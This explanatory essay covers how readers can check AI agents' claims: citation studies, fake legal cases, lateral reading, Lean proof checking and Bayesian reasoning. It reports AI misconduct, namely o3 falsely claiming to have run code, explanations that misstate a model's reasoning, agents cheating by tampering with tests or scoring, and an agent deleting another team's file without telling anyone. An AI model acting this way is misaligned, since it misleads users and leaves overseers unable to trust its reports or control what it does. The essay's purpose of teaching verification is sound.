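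The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise the brief. When the other side complained, he filed a corrected version that removed quotation marks from the erroneous statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He also wrote to the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. *Perconti* was real, so it would have passed a check that looked only at whether the case existed.

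The citation gave no reason to believe the principle, though the principle may still be true, since some other case may contain it. A reader who became more confident in the principle because of *Perconti* should return to their earlier level of confidence, or perhaps slightly below it, because a writer who knew of a case that supported the principle would probably have cited it.

Finding the original source of a claim can take several steps. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini about the Musk salute, part of the answer relied on a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the same claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader who stopped at Wikipedia would not have known whose view it was. Finding the original matters because each retelling can introduce an error or present one person's opinion as fact.

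A source can pass all these tests and still be wrong, or be accurate about something other than the claim. Microsoft's Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006 that reported such a trial. The nitrate guideline can be misread because its figure of 50 milligrams per litre counts the whole nitrate ion, whereas many laboratories report only the nitrogen in it. On that scale, the limit is about 11. If the woman's spreadsheet uses nitrogen, a reading of 15 is over the limit, even though it looks safe when compared with 50.

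### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website almost at once and searching for what other people say about whoever runs it. Many people instead read the site closely and judge it by its design, "About" page, references and tone, all of which the owner controls.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew named the practice "lateral reading" and compared it with close reading in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). They watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task was to compare the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. The fact-checkers opened new tabs, soon learned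 about the split and judged the Academy more reliable. Most of the students preferred the College, and several historians thought the two were about equally reliable.

The fact-checkers already knew more about checking, so this comparison alone can't show that lateral reading made them more accurate. Better evidence comes from *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022), a field study of 499 high-school students in one American school district. Students who had six lessons in the method improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual classes. The study measured how well students judged websites, so it doesn't show how much the lessons would help with an AI answer that mixes ten sources in one paragraph.

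There is good reason to think lateral reading also works for checking agents, because they cite pages that a lateral reader would reject within a minute. The BBC/EBU evaluators found an eBay listing cited as a source on Chinese exports, and satirical columns used as evidence without any warning. In Czechia, ChatGPT and Copilot both relied on a news site that, according to the public broadcaster Český rozhlas, the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Readers could not have learned this from the answers, but they might have found it by searching for the site's name.

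An agent can also be a convenient way to find criticism of a source. Its summary of that criticism is another claim that needs a citation, which the reader can open.

### How often citations fail

Invented references are now common enough to measure across whole scientific literatures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched large bibliographic databases for each title, used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic references, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some genuine references also fail this search because of garbled formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the later increase above it as hallucinated.

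By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. It was 0.27 percent in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many genuine ones, so an otherwise sound reference list is weak evidence that a particular entry is real. Editors did not reliably catch them either. When biology preprints with untraceable references were later published in journals, 85.3 percent of those references remained.

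Citations that exist but don't support the claim are far more common. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a program called SourceCheckup. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

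Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur together. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), but about half of the answers were fully supported. So a reader who finds one unsupported statement has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

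For the BBC/EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31 percent of all answers, more than any other kind, and significant accuracy problems in 20 percent. Of the answers that included direct quotations, 12 percent had serious errors in the quotations. In one, Perplexity rewrote a trade union leader's remark about "savage pay cuts" and presented the new wording as her own.

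Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, against 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the overall figure depends heavily on Gemini. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the study suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. The raters worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were misrepresenting, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the result. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent over about six months.

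Later agents do long research tasks and return reports with dozens of links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39 to 77 percent of the time. A reader who checks only that a link opens a relevant page would therefore miss most of the failures.

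As Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited facts that passed fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models confuse material from different pages when they have too much of it. If so, a long list of sources is a reason to check more of them.

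Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

The failure rates vary partly because studies define failure differently. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as a failure if the cited page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. They also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so they may have counted as failures some sentences that the citation was not meant to cover. The models have also changed since then. But even at the lowest failure rate, 6 percent, a report with 50 citations would contain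 about three that don't support what the agent wrote.

Few readers would find those three. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Invented cases in court

The harm from unchecked citations is best documented in courts, because a judge who finds a fake case usually writes about it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions that deal with material an AI system made up. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

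The quarterly numbers have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for the courts, and he has concluded that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

His count includes only fabrications that came to a court's attention, so it could miss many. A team of legal researchers tried to measure the rest by searching millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 for citations that didn't correspond to any case. They found no spike, according to the abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people were already bad at citing cases. A few thousand invented citations could easily go unnoticed among so many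 ordinary typing errors. Their result makes a large number of undetected fake cases less likely, but it doesn't show that fake cases are harmless, and it doesn't cover real cases that a brief misdescribes.

Misdescription may be a more persistent problem than fabrication, since searching for the case name won't reveal it. In one British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. Specialised research tools also carry this risk: a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers from legal products that look up documents before responding.

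When a filing cites an invented case, opposing lawyers waste time searching for it, and the client may lose. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a lawyer's case over false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Looking up a case takes only a few minutes, so by the rule for when a check is worth making, a lawyer should do it even if only one citation in a thousand is false.

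In a sample of 114 cases examined by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, most of the lawyers caught this way worked alone or in small firms. The Delaware brief came from a large firm with a written AI policy, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and excused the firm.

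### Letting a program do the checking

Nobody can read every page behind a hundred-citation report, so researchers have automated the work. The programs differ in detail, but most of them go through the same steps:

1. Extract the claims. The program splits the text into sentences or single facts and pairs each with its citation.
2. Retrieve the evidence. It downloads the cited page, or searches for relevant pages if the answer has no citations.
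3. Judge the support. A language model reads the claim beside the page and decides whether the page supports it.

Each step can fail. The extractor may attach a citation to the wrong sentence. The page may be behind a paywall, or may have changed since the agent read it. Reports written by teams of agents add another difficulty, as the instructions for human annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) show. The final writer may draw on a planner's outline or on short notes by several researcher agents, each of which numbers its sources separately. The same number can refer to different pages in different notes, and a sentence in the report can match a researcher's note even though the note misreports the page.

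The judge also makes mistakes. In the first version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. Onweller and colleagues mention a benchmark on which a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored about 80 percent when deciding whether a source supported a claim. Current models are probably better, but some disagreement will remain because people also differ about whether a loosely worded passage supports a precise claim.

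Suppose a judge program is right 88 percent of the time, for supported and unsupported claims alike, and 10 of the 100 claims in a report lack support. It will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 11 of the 90 supported claims, so more than half of its warnings will be false alarms. Of the 80 or so claims it passes, only about one will lack support. The program is useful for deciding which claims a person should check, but its warnings alone don't justify deleting anything. If half of the claims lacked support, as in some of the research reports, 6 of the 50 it passed would be unsupported, or 12 percent.

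Even a perfect judge would establish only that a page supports the claim, and the page may be wrong. A checker that compared Copilot's statement about the Oxford vaccine trial with the 2006 article would have found good support for it. A satirical column can support an absurd claim, and a company's website can support a flattering one. A true statement can also fail the check because the agent attached the wrong link, so the share of statements that fail is not necessarily the share that are false. In the BBC/EBU results, significant sourcing problems were about 1.5 times as common as significant errors of accuracy.

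Knowing that a page supports the agent's claim is still useful, because the reader can then judge the page instead of the agent by investigating its author, date and reputation. Lateral reading is useful for this.

### When an agent describes its own work

Only a record of an agent's activity can confirm its claims about what it did, such as "I ran the test", "I read all twelve documents" or "I double-checked the figures". In the 2023 case that Magnus describes, ChatGPT invented legal decisions and just as easily generated an assurance that it had found them in legal databases.

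Models with more tools continued to make this kind of false report. In April 2025, the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model that OpenAI was preparing to release. The testers gave o3 no way to run code, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop of its own. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number that was divisible by 3 and said it had tested it. When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake and maintained that the original number had been prime.

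When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 4.8 percent of o3's responses were deceptive in a sample of conversations typical of ChatGPT's use, compared with 2.1 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning. Deceptive responses included false reports of the model's actions. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI was measuring its own product with its own classifier, but the figures show that the behaviour is frequent enough to matter and that training can reduce it.

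Assistants also make false statements about sources. BBC/EBU's evaluators found wrong or unverifiable attributions in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. In one example, "according to CBC News" appeared above a list of links that included nothing from CBC. Perplexity and ChatGPT also wrongly told several broadcasters that they had published nothing on a subject.

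Asking the agent to check again may not help. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) asked research agents to revise reports they had written. After reflecting on its own draft, Perplexity's Sonar agent returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims. A second pass can correct mistakes if the agent searches again or runs a calculation, but the agent merely saying "I have verified this" adds almost nothing.

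The woman with the river should therefore ask for the log, which records the commands the agent issued and the output they returned. The surrounding software has to write this log, because the model can make up a log that it types into its answer. In a genuine log, she can look for the name of her file, the number of rows and the figure of 12 percent in the output. If the program read 80 rows and her file has 120, the result is wrong even though the agent did run the calculation.

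Repeating the work is an even better check when it takes little effort. A user can recalculate a spreadsheet average with an ordinary formula, a programmer can rerun the tests that an agent reported as passing, and a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Some actions can't be repeated, such as a phone call or a reading taken on a particular day, so a record made at the time may be the only evidence of them.

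A model's explanation of how it reached an answer needs similar care, because it may describe reasoning the model didn't use. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a few multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, even where it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

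Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are better in this respect but still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Another Anthropic paper from that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

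The answer, 95, was correct, and the explanation was sound arithmetic but a false account of what had happened inside the model. A reader can often check the steps of an explanation as an argument without believing that the model followed them. This doesn't work when the reader needs to know how the model reached its answer. If an agent explains that it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience, the applicant's CV can show whether the experience was missing, but not whether that was the reason. To test that, someone would have to change only the experience on the CV and see whether the decision changes.

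## Checking proofs, code and calculations by machine

Some answers contain everything a reader needs to check them. Suppose an agent states that 8,051 is 83 × 97. A reader can check this with a single multiplication, whereas finding the factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number with the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by one processor core, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

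If the product comes out right, it doesn't matter whether the agent is usually reliable or even whether it guessed. But many true answers don't come with such an easy check. If the agent states that 8,053 is prime, there is nothing to multiply, and a reader checking by simple division would have to try all 24 primes up to 89. Refuting such a claim can take less work, as when a single division showed that a number o3 had called prime was divisible by 3.

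A mathematical proof also tends to be harder to find than to check, because each step should follow from earlier ones by rules that everyone accepts. But checking a long proof by hand is slow and uncertain. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right. Hales then led a project to check every step by computer.

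### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Checking a proof by machine starts with a formal statement of the theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses the example that the square of an odd number is odd. The code defines a number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The theorem then states that if *n* is odd, so is *n* × *n*. To prove it, someone has to supply a whole number *m* for which *n* × *n* = 2*m* + 1. Squaring 2*k* + 1 gives 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, which equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so *m* is 2*k*² + 2*k*. Lean confirms the algebra from basic rules and from theorems it has already checked. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library of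 nearly 300,000.

Lean has many commands that help users find the next step in a proof. Mistakes in these commands do not endanger the result, because a small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The same is true of mistakes made by an AI system that writes Lean code. The system can make many failed attempts, and the user needs to trust only the kernel's check of the final proof.

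Until recently, people had to write most formal proofs by hand. The Kepler project took about 20 years of human work and produced 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

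On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read all the code.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Its signatories had first checked that the formal statement was right. That statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it, so nobody had written it to suit the proof. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the finished proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in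 his code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers by different programmers accepted the export.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long it took at MIT to check the proof, which mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. The fastest checker needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another needed 28 minutes. Two checkers gave no verdict because the versions supplied with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of one of them supported it and accepted the proof.

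Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

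On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all six accepted it.

### What the reader still has to trust

Someone who understands none of the proof can reasonably believe the theorem, but that belief still depends on the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement.

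Kernels are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the bogus disproof, which exploited a missing check in the kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug.

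The two bugs were unrelated, but the programs' errors were not independent in this case, because the bogus proof had exactly the form needed to get past both. A second checker protects well against accidents but less well against a proof that a person or model has fitted to the checkers' weaknesses. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had relied on, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses.

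Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. One of them, con-leche, was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) acknowledges that users must still trust three things: Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche; the consistency of set theory, which that proof assumes; and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, reduces the risk from compiler bugs, since two compilers are unlikely to share the same one.

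A proof checker's on-screen display is weaker evidence than the result of its kernel's check. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The flaw was in the code that handles text, outside the kernel, and affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The certification did not depend on check marks, because the other programs worked from the export file, where no malicious code could interfere with them.

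Axioms are statements a proof may assume without proving. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, so the checks include a list of every axiom used. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The most familiar is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

A reader who trusts the software can most easily go wrong over the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one would be more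 dangerous, because it could have a valid proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. By the count in the Xena post, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

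Some statements are also hard to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had met nobody who had carefully checked them all. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line, which Sutherland prints. In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1 (where zeta has no ordinary value), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A student of complex analysis could compare this with a textbook, although the comparison also depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta.

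A written proof can be wrong even when the formal proof that comes with it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a paper into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They find that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper would have to check that step separately.

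The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends the strictest checks for both. This precaution is sensible, though Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### The older debate about computer proof

Few readers will run any of these programs, so most people's belief in the Riemann hypothesis depends on reports that the programs ran and accepted the proof. Philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked.

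Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argued that nobody could survey the whole proof of the four-color theorem, so accepting it meant accepting two further claims. The first is that the cases hold if a suitable program returns a positive result for each, and the second is that a machine running such a program did return those results. Because the second claim is an experimental result, Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly from experience, unlike earlier theorems. He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, is so respected that others begin to write "Simon says" in place of an argument.

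Tyler Burge took the other side in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), which extends his Acceptance Principle to machines. On his view, reading a screen only gives people access to the message and is not part of what justifies believing it, so they may accept a computer's result by default, as they would a person's word, unless they have reason to doubt it.

The bogus Collatz proof is a reason for doubt. Someone who knows that Lean once accepted a false result, and that AI systems are good at finding bugs, should want to know which checkers ran and in which versions. An experimenter would give the same kind of evidence, so events support Tymoczko on this point. However, his Martians are a poor comparison with the Riemann case because they had only Simon's word, whereas anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export file and repeat the check.

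Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. Agents sometimes report runs that never took place, so Rubinstein posted his scripts and a dated log, and Sutherland posted his logs with digital fingerprints that show whether two people have the same file. Many others compiled the code themselves. Since an invented result would have had to pass all these checks, there is no reasonable doubt left that the theorem is true.

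### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Believing a theorem on this evidence is different from understanding it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to treating solutions as the goal because they see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A proof written as code with no explanation leaves most of that work undone.

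Explaining a machine-verified proof to people can take a lot of work, as Rubinstein's attempt with the Riemann proof shows. Two days after the announcement, he had a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduced the central step to 13 hypotheses and proved none of them outright. The computer had already verified the theorem, but a human reader could not yet follow the whole argument from the draft.

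In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the declaration that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully understand. He thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

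How much a reader needs to understand a machine-checked proof depends on what they want to do with it. Hundreds of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if a proof of it had been checked by machine, a mathematician could use those results without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Someone who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem needs to know how it works, and checking the proof with more kernels would not explain that.

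### Tests, reruns and recalculations

Agents mostly produce code and data analysis, and people usually check these by testing them, which is weaker than proving them correct. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it establishes little about other inputs. Suppose an agent writes a program that averages nitrate readings but treats blank cells as zero. The program will pass a test on a file with no blanks, but given readings of 40, 50 and a blank, it will report 30 instead of 45.

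Rerunning the program would give 30 again. It would confirm that the agent reported the output correctly, but would repeat any mistake in the method. The woman with the river would do better to calculate the average herself from the original readings, because that also tests how the agent treated blanks. Neither check would reveal that someone had taken the samples in the wrong months.

Programmers can sometimes prove that code is correct for every input. In a talk entitled *Lean* (2026), de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any file of less than a gigabyte returns the original file. This proof gives a much stronger guarantee than any number of tests, but, as with the mathematical theorems, the guarantee covers only the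 stated property. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a pair of programs that copied their input would also satisfy it.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also make a test pass without doing what the user wanted. If it can see that the expected average is 45, it can write a program that always returns 45, or it can edit the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common enough to make a passed test weaker evidence that the program works.

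The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. Rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found in July that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

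These figures show that "all tests pass" is much stronger evidence from some agents than from others, though they don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where shortcuts may be rarer or harder to find. Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 programming tasks correctly, and all 80 solutions pass the tests. The first agent never cheats, and 2 of its 20 faulty programs pass by luck, so 80 of its 82 passing programs, or 98 percent, are correct. The second finds a way to make 15 of its 20 faulty programs pass, so 80 of its 95 passing programs, or 84 percent, are correct. The likelihood ratio is 10 for the first agent, meaning that a correct program is 10 times as likely to pass as a faulty one, but only 1.3 for the second.

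The Riemann proof was safe from this kind of cheating because the statement it had to prove came from Mathlib, and separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code had not changed that statement. A user can get similar protection for ordinary software by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and by comparing the visible test files with the originals after the agent finishes. The user can also detect a program that always returns 45 by running it on a few inputs they choose themselves.

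Hidden tests won't detect damage outside what they measure. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent would have passed a test of free space, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

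## Checking a claim against established knowledge

Many claims come without a proof to run or a log to inspect, but readers can often check them against what they already know about the subject. If an agent told the woman with the river data that her nitrate readings averaged 12,000 milligrams per litre, she could reject the figure without opening her spreadsheet. In terms of Bayes' theorem, she would assign that figure a tiny prior probability from general knowledge, and the agent's assertion is too weak as evidence to overcome it.

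### Hume on miracles

The best-known argument of this kind is about religion. In *Of Miracles*, Hume imagines being told that a dead man came back to life. He asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened, and says he will "always reject the greater miracle". On this view, testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous.

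Hume wrote this before Bayes's theorem appeared in print in 1763, but it is easy to restate in terms of odds. After hearing a report, a person should think the event more likely than not only if the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio exceed 1. If the odds against a resurrection are a billion to one, the report has to be more than a billion times as probable if the resurrection happened as if it did not.

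*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) gives one case where Hume's rule works and another where it fails. In the first, a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9 percent of the time. Among a billion people, 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition test positive, but so do 999,999 of those who don't, so only about one positive result in a thousand is correct. Hume's rule works here because a false result is much more probable than the condition.

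The second case is a lottery with 1,000 tickets, whose winning number a local newspaper prints correctly 99 percent of the time. The newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won. The holder of that ticket should be 99 percent confident that the report is right. Under Hume's rule, the holder should not believe it, because a misprint (1 percent) is more probable than a win for 718 (0.1 percent). But a misprint could show any of 999 wrong numbers, so if another ticket had won, the chance of the newspaper printing 718 would be only about 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99,000, which far outweighs the prior odds of 999 to 1 against 718.

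Richard Price, a critic of Hume, held that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, whatever he reports is 90 percent likely to be true, however unlikely it was beforehand. This gives the right answer for the lottery but not for the genetic test. Millican's revision of Hume's rule works for both because it compares the event's prior probability with the probability of a false report of that exact event.

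The revised rule matters for AI answers because so many of them are specific. If an agent says that a minor poet was born on 14 March 1871, the date's very low prior is no reason to doubt the answer, since a mistake could have produced any of thousands of other dates. The agent may still be unreliable about minor poets. Cases where mistakes tend to be the same, as when a question is likely to elicit a popular misconception, are closer to the genetic test.

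### Putting numbers on a surprising claim

Suppose an agent states that a cheap vitamin halves deaths from a common cancer. Most hopes of this kind have come to nothing, so the reader gives the claim a prior of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the agent would say this in 95 percent of cases where such a claim was true and in 1 percent of cases where it was false, which makes the likelihood ratio 95. Then:

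odds after the statement = 1/9,999 × 95 ≈ 0.0095

Out of a million claims like this one, 100 would be true, and the agent would assert 95 of them. It would also assert 9,999 of the 999,900 false ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 claims it asserted would therefore be true, which gives a credence of just under 1 percent.

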